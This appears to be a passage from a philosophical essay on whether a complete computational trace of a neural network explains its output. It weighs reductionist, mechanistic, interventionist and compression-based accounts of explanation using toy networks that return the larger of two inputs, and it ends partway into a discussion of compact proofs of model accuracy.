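Putnam also argued that the laws of economics do not follow from physics without extra assumptions that are accidental from the point of view of physics. For instance, we could not tell from a complete description of people's brains whether they live under capitalism. Lugg answers that many reductions within physics also need such assumptions. We can derive Kepler's laws from Newton's only if we add that the sun is far heavier than the planets and that all the bodies are far apart, and even then only approximately. To derive the pressure of a gas, we need facts about its container. The peg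 example also depends on an accidental fact, since the laws of physics do not imply that anyone will carve a peg.

Lugg seems right about this, and networks support his point. That network A has a weight of −1 between b and its first hidden unit cannot be derived from the laws of arithmetic. We add that fact to the arithmetic to derive the output, and nobody considers the derivation defective because of it.

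Sober replied to the peg example that Putnam may not care about the particles, but other people may, and for perfectly good reasons. He wrote that there is a difference "between explaining too much and not explaining at all". Saying that the peg goes through one hole and not the other because it is green would be a real failure to explain, because the peg's colour, unlike its particles, plays no causal part in what happens, whatever anyone's interests are.

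A defender of Putnam might answer that the peg's particles seem as irrelevant as its colour. The peg would still have gone through one hole and not the other if it had not been green, or if its particles had been different but its dimensions the same. Sober replies that this test cannot sensibly be applied to the dimensions. It would require changing them while keeping every particle as it was, which is impossible because the particles fix the dimensions. The test therefore cannot show that the dimensions cause the result and the particles do not.

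Sober's own example is smoking. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains one of two harmful ingredients. With invented figures, say that the first gives a smoker a 30% chance of lung cancer, the second gives a 10% chance, and half of all smokers inhale each. The chance of cancer for smokers in general is then

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%.

We can explain one woman's cancer by saying that she smoked, which goes with the 20% figure, or more narrowly by saying that she inhaled the first ingredient, which goes with the 30% figure. The two ingredients may also cause different tumours that respond to different treatments. By Putnam's standard, the narrower explanation is terrible or no explanation at all, and Sober remarks that oncologists are lucky not to have adopted that standard.

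Sober concludes that generality and depth are both virtues of an explanation. Scientists want both, and no objective rule ranks them. Someone may legitimately prefer the explanation that cites the peg's geometry to the one that cites its particles, but that preference reflects their interests, and the particle account still explains. Sober thinks scientists are right to prefer theories that unify many phenomena when they are deciding which theory to believe. But here we already accept both accounts as true, so we are only choosing how much detail we want.

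The green peg example helps Sober less than he thinks. If a dye makes the peg green, the list of particles includes the dye's molecules and whatever makes them absorb red light. The complete particle story therefore includes the peg's color, which Sober calls irrelevant, and a reader who didn't already know the answer couldn't distinguish that fact from the ones that matter. A trace of a neural network's computation has the same problem. Putnam can fairly say that an account should separate what made a difference from what did not, and philosophers have since tried to state exactly which details an explanation needs.

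Putnam can no longer claim that the particle story fails to explain, or that the more general explanation is always better. He is still right that a deduction can be complete and leave a person without the answer they wanted. Sober can still claim that every single event with a higher-level explanation also has one in terms of its parts, but his claim about taste needs qualifying. Which question someone asks depends on their interests, but once they have asked it, some answers are better than others. In the smoking example, a doctor who has to choose a treatment needs to know the ingredient, whatever their taste in explanations.

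### Money, pain and the larger of two numbers

Reducing a law is harder than explaining a single event, and *Special Sciences* (Fodor 1974) argues that most laws outside physics resist reduction. Fodor's example is Gresham's law in economics, roughly that bad money drives out good. He is willing to believe that each exchange of money is a physical event that obeys the laws of physics, a view he calls token physicalism. Reduction also requires a bridge law connecting "exchange of money" with a single kind of physical thing. But people pay with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signed cheques. A physical description that covered all of these would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of alternatives, and Fodor sees no chance that the items on it would share a law of physics.

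Philosophers call such kinds multiply realisable, meaning that many different lower-level arrangements can produce the same higher-level property. Pain is the usual example, since a human, a lizard and an octopus may all feel it with quite different nervous systems. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* judges that memory is probably multiply realisable but that water is not.

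Sober argues that if we know which physical law leads from each cause on the list to its effect, and we know that the list is complete, the higher-level law follows. He sees no reason why the word "or" should stop this derivation from explaining the law. "Water boils above 100°C" is also a kind of list, since it covers 101°C, 102°C and so on. Other critics of Fodor defend only local reductions. There may be no single physical account of pain, but there could be one of human pain and another of octopus pain.

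"A network that returns the larger of two numbers" is also a multiply realisable kind, and it shows that the items on such a list may have much or little in common. The doubling and halving of weights around r(a−b) that left network A's outputs unchanged works with any positive number in place of 2. That gives infinitely many networks, but a single formula covers them, much as "above 100°C" covers all the temperatures at which water boils. To include network B we have to add an "or", and to include the lookup table, which has no weights, we have to add another. The items then share only the property we started with, that each returns the larger of two numbers for the inputs it can handle.

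*Can psychological software be reduced to physiological hardware* points out that physically different computers can compute the same function, even with different programs, and that computer scientists are usually interested only in the high-level similarity. Mechanistic interpretability is an exception because its purpose is to find out which of the possible programs a particular network is running. It therefore looks for local reductions, one network at a time. Fodor's argument does not count against this, but it implies that an account of how one model performs a task may not carry over to another model, even if both perform it equally well.

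### Reducing to simple laws and building up from them

The physicist Philip Anderson made a different distinction in his short 1972 article *More Is Different*. He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that someone who knew those laws could use them to reconstruct the universe. He argued that new properties appear at each new scale of size and complexity, and that understanding them takes new concepts and as much creativity as understanding the level below. He therefore rejected the idea that psychology is applied biology or that biology is applied chemistry.

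Anderson took his examples from physics and chemistry. In a molecule of ammonia, one nitrogen atom sits to one side of three hydrogen atoms and flips from one side to the other tens of billions of times a second. On average the molecule is therefore symmetrical, as quantum mechanics leads one to expect. A sugar molecule also has two forms, left-handed and right-handed, but it is so much bigger that it stays in one form for far longer than anyone could observe. The same laws apply to both molecules, but a chemist has to treat sugar's handedness as a lasting property rather than average over the two forms.

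Anderson argues from what people can do with the laws once they have them, whereas Fodor argues from higher-level kinds that don't correspond to lower-level ones. In one respect a neural network is a better case for the reductionist than the universe is, because we can start at the bottom and reconstruct what happens, as computers routinely do when they carry out the arithmetic of large models. But this reconstructs outputs one at a time. It would not give anyone the idea of describing those outputs as flattery or sarcasm, just as solving the equations for each atom would not give a chemist the idea of handedness. Somebody has to come up with the concept before they can check it against the arithmetic.

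### Whether "7 is the larger input" beats the trace

Someone who asks why network A returned 7 on (7, 2) could get three answers. The first is that A returns the larger input, which is 7. The second is the mechanistic account, that A started from b and added the amount by which a exceeded it. The third is the trace. How good each answer is depends on what the person wants to know next.

| Question | "A returns the larger input" | "A starts from b and adds any excess of a" | Trace of A on (7, 2) |
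|---|---|---|---|
| Why did A return 7? | 7 is larger than 2 | 2 + 5 = 7 | Eighteen steps and three uses of r that end in 7 |
| What will A return on (8, 2)? | 8 | 2 + 6 = 8 | No answer without a new trace |
| Why did A and B both return 7? | Both return the larger input | No answer for B, which starts from a | No answer for B, which has a different trace |
| Why does A return 2 if r(a−b) stays at zero? | No answer | A loses the excess, which was 5 | The final sum loses its first term, which was 5 |

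The question about A and B has the same form as Sober's case of two pegs and two boards. He says that a general answer unifies the two systems, that the detailed answers show how they differ, and that neither is objectively better. But one answer does seem better once we specify what we want to know. To explain why A and B agree, we have to cite something they share, and their hidden activations on (7, 2) don't show what that is. To predict the effects of damage, we need the details. On (3, 5), A still returns 5 when r(a−b) stays at zero, but B returns 3 when r(b−a) stays at zero. We could not predict this difference from knowing only that both networks return the larger input. Sober's general reason is that higher-level facts do not improve our predictions once we know everything about the lower level, whereas someone who knows only the higher-level facts can usually predict better by learning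 about the lower level.

"7 is the larger input" is therefore more than a general version of the trace, since it answers a question that the trace does not. But it has a weakness that is easy to miss in the peg example. It explains nothing unless A always returns the larger input, and a run on (7, 2) cannot establish that. A network with only two of A's hidden units and the output r(a−b) + r(b) returns 7 on (7, 2) and 5 on (3, 5), and it is right for every pair of positive numbers. On (−4, −9), however, it returns 5, which is neither input. Anyone who had tested it only on positive numbers would have said that it returned 7 because 7 was larger. That explanation would have relied on a false law, although the trace on (7, 2) would still have been correct.

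We know the law holds for network A because the proof derives it from the weights, for every a and b at once. This is a small reduction in Nagel's sense, with a bridge between the activation r(a−b) and the excess of a over b. It is quite different from a trace. Sober separates the claim that lower-level science can explain every single event from the claim that it can explain every higher-level law. For networks, the guarantee is that every single output can be derived. To establish a law from traces alone, someone would have to run the network on every input the law covers, and would still need the concept of "larger" to say what the runs had in common.

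Freeborn (2026) describes a reductive kind of understanding that requires both a higher-level description and its derivation from a more fundamental one. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* is about what networks understand about the world, but its definitions apply to any agent, including a person studying a network. On his account, an agent understands a property of a system if it has a model that tracks real regularities in the system, stable bridge principles connect the model to the system, and the agent can derive the property from the model without having memorised the answers. The understanding is reductive when the model is itself a higher-level approximation that follows from the system's more fundamental description. Following Nagel and Schaffner, he suggests three criteria for this: the terms of the two levels connect, the derivation succeeds, and its result is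 strongly analogous to the higher-level account.

By this standard, a person with a collection of traces is like the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who had excellent tables of past planetary positions. Freeborn grants that Brahe understood a little, since he could predict positions by filling in the gaps between his observations. Kepler understood more because he could derive the positions from an ellipse, and Newton understood still more because he could derive the ellipse from a law of force. For network A, the statement "it returns the larger input" corresponds to the ellipse, and the proof from the weights corresponds to Newton's law.

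Freeborn doubts that deep learning systems often reach this kind of understanding of their subject matter. He argues that they pick up real patterns, but in fragments, and seldom derive them from anything deeper. Researchers who study these systems are in a similar position if they have found patterns in a model's behavior but cannot yet derive them from its weights. However, they can examine the weights, whereas Kepler had no access to the level underlying his elliptical orbits.

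## Which details an explanation needs and whether anyone must grasp it

Putnam objected that the particle story of the peg contains a mass of detail that has nothing to do with the holes, and that no person could take it in. A trace can have either fault without the other. Anyone can read the eighteen steps of network A's trace, even if some of them don't matter. A chatbot's trace might still run to billions of lines after being cut down to the steps that affected its answer.

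### Parts, activities and organisation

Interpretability researchers borrow their idea of a mechanism from philosophers of biology, mainly from a 2000 article by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) summarises it. The three philosophers call the parts of a mechanism entities and what those parts do activities. In a nerve cell, for example, channels in the membrane open and let charged atoms through, which produces the electrical pulse the cell uses to signal. A channel is itself a mechanism with smaller parts, but explanations "bottom out" at components that a given science treats as unproblematic.

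Mechanists insist that explanations describe a system's parts because many accurate models leave them out. *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation* (Craver, 2014) calls these phenomenal models. Snell's law gives the angle at which a beam of light bends on entering water, but it does not explain why light bends at all. In 1952, Hodgkin and Huxley published equations for how easily sodium and potassium cross a nerve cell's membrane at each voltage. The equations were surprisingly accurate, but nobody knew how the membrane let sodium and potassium through until other scientists discovered ion channels.

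In 2011, Kaplan and Craver distinguished explanatory models from others by a requirement called model-to-mechanism mapping, or 3M. As quoted in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), 3M requires that the variables of an explanatory model correspond to components, activities and organisational features of the mechanism, and that the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between the components.

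Siegel and Craver (2023) point out in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* that a phenomenal law can still explain something. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops. The gas law helps to explain the pop because it relates the temperature of the gas to its volume. But if Anna asks why gases expand when heated, the law is only a more precise statement of what she wants explained. The same is true of the statement that network A returns the larger input. It helps to explain why A returned 7 when somebody typed 7 and 2, but only an account of the units can explain why A returns the larger input.

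The trace easily meets the 3M requirement, because every number in it corresponds to something the machine computed and every step corresponds to a causal relation. But Siegel and Craver say that 3M only separates models that reveal something about the mechanism from models that reveal nothing. We can't use it to decide which lines of the trace belong in the explanation.

### Craver's test for what belongs to a mechanism

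In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver proposed that a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. The hippocampus, a brain region, meets both conditions for memory. People with damage to it struggle to form new memories, and its activity changes when healthy people memorise something.

In network A, the unit r(a−b) passes. The damage test showed that changing the unit changes the output. In the other direction, swapping the inputs to (2, 7) makes the network pass on b instead of a, and the unit's activation falls from 5 to 0.

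If we add a fourth hidden unit, r(a+b), to network A and give it a weight of 0 to the output, its activation is 9 on (7, 2) and 8 on (3, 5), so it responds to what the network is doing. But the network multiplies that activation by zero, so changing the unit never changes the output. The unit therefore fails half of Craver's test and is not part of the mechanism, but the trace still records it. The enlarged network has twelve weights, so its trace has 24 multiplications and additions and four uses of r. Seven of these 28 entries, a quarter, concern the added unit.

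The test seems to wrongly count the power supply as a component, because cutting the power changes the output and running the network changes how much power the machine draws. Craver answers that stopping everything at once is a crude effect, whereas a real component makes a specific difference. That seems right, but applying the test then requires judgement about which effects are specific enough.

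A researcher can also easily misapply the test to Network A. On (7, 2), the unit r(−b) is already zero, so switching it off does nothing and it looks idle. Raising it to 3 would reveal its role, because the output would fall to 4. Trying (−4, −9) would also reveal it, because switching the unit off there changes the output from −4 to 5. Anyone who switches off parts one at a time on a single input will discard parts that the network needs.

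### Whether more detail makes a better explanation

Critics have accused mechanists of believing that more detail always makes an explanation better. Craver denies holding this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. In a 2020 reply, he and Kaplan defend the position that more *relevant* detail is better. Craver's example of irrelevant detail is the yellow fingers of a smoker called Carla. People with yellow fingers often get lung cancer, but citing Carla's fingers makes an explanation of her cancer worse. By that standard, the seven lines about the idle unit are a defect in the trace, even though they are all true.

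Michael Strevens turned this thought into a procedure in *Depth* (2008). An explainer starts with a set of true statements about causes that together entail the event, then removes them one at a time. If the rest still entail the event, the removed statement described something that made no difference, and it stays out. When no more statements can be removed, the explainer makes each remaining one as general as possible while the set still entails the event.

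Suppose a program prints "yes" whenever network A's output is above 4, and it has just printed "yes" for (7, 2). To explain why, we can drop the statements about the idle unit. We still need some form of the statement that r(a−b) was 5, but not the exact value. Since r(b) was 2 and r(−b) was 0, any value above 2 would have led to "yes". Under Strevens's rule, we therefore replace "r(a−b) was 5" with "r(a−b) was more than 2".

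On a strict reading of Strevens, the explanation has to describe A's own way of finding the larger number. Saying only that the larger input was above 4 would also cover network B and the lookup table, and Strevens doesn't allow statements that group different causal processes together. Such a statement would in effect join those processes with an "or", as in the cases Fodor and Sober argued about.

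Much of a large model's trace would probably fail the same test. Engineers often run language models with their weights rounded to fewer digits and see little change in the answers. So the last digits of most activations are irrelevant to why the model produced one word rather than another, even though they affect the exact probabilities.

Strevens thinks the leaner account is the better explanation. Craver disagrees. He thinks that people often leave out relevant details for good practical reasons, since an ideally complete explanation would be unwieldy, but that those details are still part of the explanation.

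### Woodward and details that stop mattering

Both approaches need an account of what it means to make a difference. Craver and Kaplan use James Woodward's theory, interventionism. In this theory, roughly, X causes Y if there is some way to intervene on X that would change Y. An explanation is better the more we can learn from it about what would have happened if things had been different.

*Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward 2018) uses an example from Stephen Yablo to show how a true explanation can leave something out. A pigeon trained to peck at anything red sees a scarlet target and pecks. "It pecked because the target was scarlet" is true, since the pigeon would not have pecked at a blue target. But this explanation leaves out that the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. "It pecked because the target was red" conveys the whole pattern.

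Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance helps explain when we may ignore the lower level. Details are conditionally irrelevant if they can affect the outcome, but no longer do so once we fix some coarser variable. For example, once we fix a gas's temperature and volume, what each molecule is doing almost never affects the pressure.

When the larger input to network A is 7, changing the smaller one from 2 to 3 changes the hidden activations from 5, 2 and 0 to 4, 3 and 0, but the output stays 7. While the network is intact, the activations make no further difference to the output once we know the larger input. This is no longer true if someone damages the network, so "the larger input was 7" can replace the activations only when the question is about inputs. Woodward accepts such limits, allowing that details may be irrelevant to one outcome but relevant to another, or irrelevant only over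 a certain range.

Laura Franklin-Hall objects that, by Woodward's own standard, a higher-level explanation is always poorer than a microscopic one because it mentions fewer of the things the outcome depends on. Woodward replies that if the details are conditionally irrelevant, the outcome does not depend on them in any further way, so leaving them out loses nothing. He claims only that the higher-level explanation is no worse for someone who could write out both. That is enough for people who can write out only the higher-level one.

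Not every system can be modelled without its microscopic details. Woodward cites the physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, who consider it fortunate that engineers can model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks. If every microscopic detail mattered, we would have what they call "model chaos". A trained network may not be like the bulldozer. Its answer might depend on billions of weights in a way that no small set of coarser variables captures, and then no short higher-level explanation of that answer exists.

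Woodward also directly answers the argument from the guarantee. He distinguishes claiming that a derivation exists from producing one, and by this standard a guarantee that one exists explains nothing. In the mid-1950s, Richard Feynman said that he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped to create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer later won a Nobel Prize for showing what superconductivity depends on.

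A printed trace is a harder case because it does show a derivation, and Woodward does not require that a human be able to follow it. But the trace shows only how one output arose from one input, not a pattern across inputs. We need another trace to find out what a different prompt would have produced.

### Abstract, but detailed enough to run

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, consider how much an account can leave out and still be an account of a mechanism. They address a related problem, whether an artificial network can explain part of a brain. Nobody expects artificial units to match neurons one for one. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) notes that 3M may be too restrictive for such models, since it seems to require a fairly direct match between parts.

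Cao and Yamins therefore propose a revised version, 3M++, with two requirements. First, the model must be abstract but detailed enough to be "runnable", meaning that it accepts the same kind of input as the real system, performs the relevant task and predicts the system's patterns of behaviour. Second, researchers must match the model to a brain by the same principles they already use to match one animal's brain to another's.

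We can also apply the first demand to accounts of networks. "It compares its two inputs" is abstract, but nobody could run it, because it leaves out what to do after comparing them. The full list of weights can be run but is not abstract. The trace is neither abstract nor runnable, because it leaves nothing out and records only a single run, so it cannot take a new input. "Start from b and add any excess of a" meets the demand, since it fits in a line of code and gives 8 for (8, 2).

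An account can be runnable without being true or easy to grasp. "Start from a and add any excess of b" runs just as well but describes the wrong network, so the parts of an account must also match the parts of the network. A runnable program of ten million lines could be a considerable abstraction from a large model and still be hard to grasp.

### The mechanism itself or somebody's grasp of it

Putnam's other complaint is that no person could take the story in. Craver thinks the word "explain" has several senses. A teacher, Jon, explains nerve signals to a class. Equations also explain them, and so, in a slightly strained sense, does the picture in Jon's mind. But we also say that the flow of charged atoms across the membrane explains the signal, and this sense does not require Jon, a class or a text.

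On the ontic view, which Craver defends and traces to Wesley Salmon, this last sense is the basic one. The explanation of a phenomenon is the set of things in the world that produce it, and it exists whether or not anyone finds it. Lectures and models are good explanations to the extent that they describe those things correctly. Craver accepts that some phenomena may therefore have explanations and still be too complex for us ever to understand.

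His main argument is that we need the ontic sense to tell understanding from the illusion of it. Suppose Jon teaches that black holes inside the cell produce nerve signals. The students follow the lecture, enjoy it and repeat it in the exam, but they still lack an explanation of nerve signals, and the only way to see what they lack is to look at the cell.

Defenders of the epistemic view hold that explaining is something people do with representations. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen call it "essentially a cognitive activity". Henk de Regt gave the view its most detailed form in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017). He argues that scientists understand a phenomenon only if they can explain it with a theory they have the skills to use, which he calls an intelligible theory. One sign that a theory is intelligible to scientists is that they can see roughly what follows from it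 without an exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as flying molecules can see that heating a sealed tin raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

Someone who knows that network A starts from b and adds any excess of a over b has this kind of grasp. They can see that when b is the smaller input, raising it slightly will not change the output, because the excess falls by as much as b rises. Someone who has only the trace has to redo the sum with the new value of b to find this out.

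Part of this dispute is about words, and the argument from the guarantee seems stronger than it is because of the confusion. In the ontic sense, every output of every network has an explanation, just as every thunderstorm does. But people who ask whether anyone can explain a chatbot's answer want a text that somebody can use, and an explanation in the ontic sense can exist without one.

Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, report that some scholars count a simple "toy" model as an explanation if it gives insight, even when it is inaccurate, while others hold that a model can explain a system even if people barely understand the model. This disagreement matters for anyone who intends to change a network. Someone who relies on the simple but false account that network A "starts from a" will be wrong about what each unit does. An accurate account that nobody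 can grasp won't mislead them in this way, but it may not help them either.

Colaço and colleagues also ask to whom an explanation must be intelligible, and they point out that the answer changes over time. Ideas that baffled one generation of scientists have become the foundations of the next generation's work. This is a good reason not to dismiss an account of a network just because its concepts are unfamiliar. But the trace is unlikely to become intelligible in the same way, because its concepts are already familiar and the difficulty is its number of lines.

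### A proof that nobody can read through

Mathematicians faced a similar difficulty in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map without giving two regions that share a border the same colour.

The strategy of the proof is easy to follow. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them. If it contained a region with only three neighbours, we could remove that region and colour the rest with four colours, because the remaining map is smaller. We could then put the region back and give it a colour that none of its neighbours has. Four colours would be enough for the whole map, which is a contradiction, so the smallest such map contains no region with three neighbours.

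Mathematicians had long known that every map has a region with at most five neighbours, and that a cleverer version of this argument deals with four neighbours, but they could not extend it to five. To handle that case, Appel and Haken used a list of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of these arrangements, and a computer spent more than a thousand hours checking that each one leads to the same sort of contradiction. In the 1990s, another team cut the list to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier used a proof-checking program to verify a complete version of the proof.

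The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this was a new kind of proof, because no mathematician could survey it, meaning read it through and see that it works. Many mathematicians accepted the theorem but complained that they still did not know why four colours are enough. On de Regt's view their complaint was justified, because checking a thousand cases by machine gives nobody a sense of what will happen in the next one. The ontic view is harder to apply, because no mechanism causes four colours to be enough. But Craver allows explanatory structures that are not causal, such as symmetries. A defender of the ontic view could therefore say that the theorem holds because every map contains one of these arrangements, whether or not anyone can survey them.

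The proof is still a much better candidate for an explanation than a trace is. It covers infinitely many maps, whereas a trace covers one input. It also has an outline, which a trace lacks, and a person can grasp that outline and leave the cases to the machine. The example suggests that an explanation need not be intelligible in every detail, provided that somebody can grasp what the unread part is meant to establish.

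### The trace under each account

For a large network, the accounts give these verdicts on whether the complete trace explains the output it ends in:

| Account | What it asks for | Verdict on the trace | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3M | Variables and dependencies that match the mechanism | Passes, at the minimum | Every number and step matches something the machine did |
| Craver's ontic view | All the relevant factors and only those, grasped or not | Fails as it stands | It mixes idle steps with relevant ones |
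| Strevens's removal rule | Nothing that the event would follow without | Fails until someone prunes it | It keeps idle units and needless digits |
| Woodward's interventionism | A displayed pattern of what depends on what | Mostly fails | It shows one case, and every "what if" needs another trace |
| Runnable abstraction | A coarser description that can take new inputs | Fails | It is neither coarser nor able to run |
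| De Regt's epistemic view | A theory that scientists can use without exact calculation | Fails | Nobody can take it in, and using it means calculating |

The trace fails even on the ontic view, which is surprising because a defender of the trace would naturally turn to that view. The ontic view does not require anyone to understand an explanation, which seems to remove the only objection to the trace. But Craver holds that an explanation consists of "all and only" the relevant features of the mechanism, and the trace includes everything that happened inside the network without separating what mattered from what did not. The trace is also a text, whereas on the ontic view the computation that took place in the machine is what explains the output. A text about that computation counts as an explanation only if it picks out the right features.

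The defender can correctly reply that the trace contains the explanation, since deleting the irrelevant lines would leave exactly what Craver asks for. But nobody can tell which lines to delete by reading the trace. The idle unit's zero weight is easy to spot only because the network is tiny. In a large model, researchers have to change parts of the model and observe the effects, work that the guarantee seemed to make unnecessary.

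### Applying the accounts to trained networks

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms. They should look for "epistemically relevant elements", which are robust patterns that underlie the system's behaviour and bear on what the investigator wants to know. This approach is useful for understanding CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. When somebody stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP identified the apple as a phone. Nobody had expected this from ordinary reliability tests. Researchers who looked inside the network found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

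Their main case is a study that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2020 and 2021 on an image classifier called InceptionV1. The researchers sorted the units in the first five layers into families by what they respond to, such as edges, lines or curves. They then traced the connections back from the curve units to find their inputs. To rule out that these units had merely learned certain curved objects, they tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fills. One of the researchers also used the resulting account to set a curve detector's weights by hand, and it responded to pictures much as the trained one did. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but its description takes a few sentences. Simple edge filters combine into rough lines, which combine into lines and early curves, which in turn combine into curves.

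The hand-built detector is a runnable abstraction of the kind Cao and Yamins require. It is stronger evidence than the diagrams, because a detector built from a wrong account would probably have behaved differently. But it covers one ability in the early layers of an image network, and Kästner and Crook themselves present it as a proof of principle. Much of the field has since turned to language models.

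Rabiza follows the same approach, but looks for the parts mainly among circuits and patterns across many units, because examining a single unit seldom reveals what it contributes to the whole. This is another objection to the trace, which consists entirely of single numbers. Rabiza also applies the idea of bottoming out to networks. Mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and where the explanation should stop depends on practical considerations and on what the people who need it want to know.

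Williams and colleagues go further and suggest that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts. They point to a problem with sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding features in a model's activations. Depending on the experimenter's settings, the technique finds a few broad features or many narrow ones, and researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. Many researchers conclude that the correct division has yet to be found. Williams and colleagues instead compare the problem to biology, where researchers do not ask whether the cell or the organ is the correct level. In their view, a division is good if it helps people to understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, and different purposes may call for different divisions.

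The three papers therefore describe different kinds of explanation. Kästner and Crook want "holistic" explanations that capture the entire functional structure of a trained network. Rabiza expects a hierarchy of mechanisms that people explore as far down as they need to. Williams and colleagues expect several overlapping accounts that may never merge into one.

All three also tie the choice of parts to somebody's purposes. This conflicts less than it may seem to with Craver's claim that an explanation is an objective portion of the world's causal structure, because purposes affect which question a researcher asks about a network but not what happens when the researcher changes a unit. Bushnaq's two descriptions of his imagined model, one in terms of animals and the other in terms of attributes, can both be correct because they match on every activation. But only one of "it starts from a"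 and "it starts from b" can be correct about network A, since only one predicts the result of the damage test.

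## Measuring an explanation by its length

If a trace is a poor explanation because it is so long, an obvious remedy is to measure the length of explanations and prefer shorter ones. Mathematicians have had an exact measure of this kind since the 1960s. Interpretability researchers have since built another, which counts the steps needed to prove that a network works.

### The shortest program and the zip file

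The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the data and then stops. A string of a million sevens has very low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have such a program.

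Switching programming languages changes the measure by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. A more serious limitation is that no program can compute the complexity of every string. People can find a short description of something, but they usually can't prove that no shorter one exists.

Short programs sometimes look very much like explanations. A one-line program can generate the lookup table with 10,000 rows, one for each pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, by printing the larger number in each pair. The person who filled in the table was following the same rule.

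In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that to understand something is to compress information about it into a form the mind can use. The person holds a small kernel and can generate from it whatever they need to know. For example, someone who knows that network A starts from b and adds any excess of a over b has such a kernel, and can work out results without memorizing them.

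The standard objection, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi also raise, is that zipping a file makes it shorter without explaining anything. A zip program replaces repeated stretches of a file with pointers to earlier copies and gives common characters shorter codes. Zipping the traces of network A for all 10,000 pairs would shrink them a great deal, since they repeat the same steps with different numbers. But to find out what A returns on (8, 2), we would have to unpack the file, which gives back the original traces. Wilkenfeld can fairly answer that a zip file is not in a form the mind can use, but nobody has measured that kind of usefulness.

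Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't account for how long a program takes to run. Together with the weights, a short loop that feeds every possible prompt to a chatbot and records the arithmetic completely describes all the chatbot's traces, but it saves no work. Jason Gross made this point in the interview with Filan and concluded that researchers should try to shorten the computation rather than the description of the network. Filan suggested zipping an account of what each part of the network does and counting the bits. Gross replied that if a network computes the maximum perfectly, its shortest description is "it computes the maximum", which leaves out how the network does it. By that measure, networks A and B would have the same explanation.

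A longer description of a network can take fewer steps to follow on a given input. Describing the network in terms of a huge number of features may take up more space than its weights do, but if only a few features are active on any one input, following the computation on that input may take far fewer steps.

### Proving a lower bound on accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a measurement. They reasoned that someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it works without trying every input. The theorem to be proved always has the same form:

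the network's average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b.

The proof has two parts. One is a program that computes the number b from the network's weights. The other is a pen-and-paper argument that, for any weights, b never exceeds the network's true accuracy. To prove the theorem for a particular network, the researchers run the program on its weights and record the run. This record is much longer than the argument, so they take its length as the length of the proof. The length therefore measures the work needed to check a proof, excluding any time spent finding it.

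The program can use an explanation of the network, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, require the bound to be valid even when the explanation is false. Otherwise an "explanation" could consist of the claim that the network is always right.

Two proofs about a network's accuracy need no understanding of how it works. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes the most steps, and doing nothing proves that the accuracy is at least 0. Other proofs fall in between. For example, running a perfect network on half of the inputs proves that its accuracy is at least 50%. Gross told Filan that a proof based on understanding has to beat this baseline trade-off between steps and accuracy.

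The proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does the most harm possible. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. In ordinary ablation experiments, researchers instead switch the unexplained parts off, or set them to an average value, and see whether the network still works.

The imperfect version of network A, with a weight of 0.98 instead of 1 on r(a−b), shows the difference this makes. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 63, and an output counts as right if it is less than half a unit from the larger input. Checking all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs by brute force, at eighteen multiplications and additions each, takes 73,728 steps. A person who understands the network knows that its output is exact unless a is larger than b, in which case it falls short by 2% of a − b. The output is therefore right whenever a − b is below 25, which is true for all but 780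 pairs. A few lines of arithmetic thus prove that the accuracy is exactly 3,316/4,096, or about 81%.

Suppose someone knows only that the network is exact when a is not larger, and that otherwise it may be wrong by up to 2% of 63, or 1.26. They don't know that the error shrinks with the excess, so they have to assume an error of 1.26 on each of the 2,016 pairs in which a is larger. They can prove an accuracy of only 2,080/4,096, or 51%. Their proof is just as valid and about as short, but its bound is weaker because they understand less about the network.

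### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from different random starting weights, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and none of the hidden rectifier units found in networks A and B. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

The computation in these networks separates into three paths. One path determines how much attention each of the four numbers gets. Another turns the attended numbers into 64 scores, one for each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. The last path adds a direct contribution from the final number in the input.

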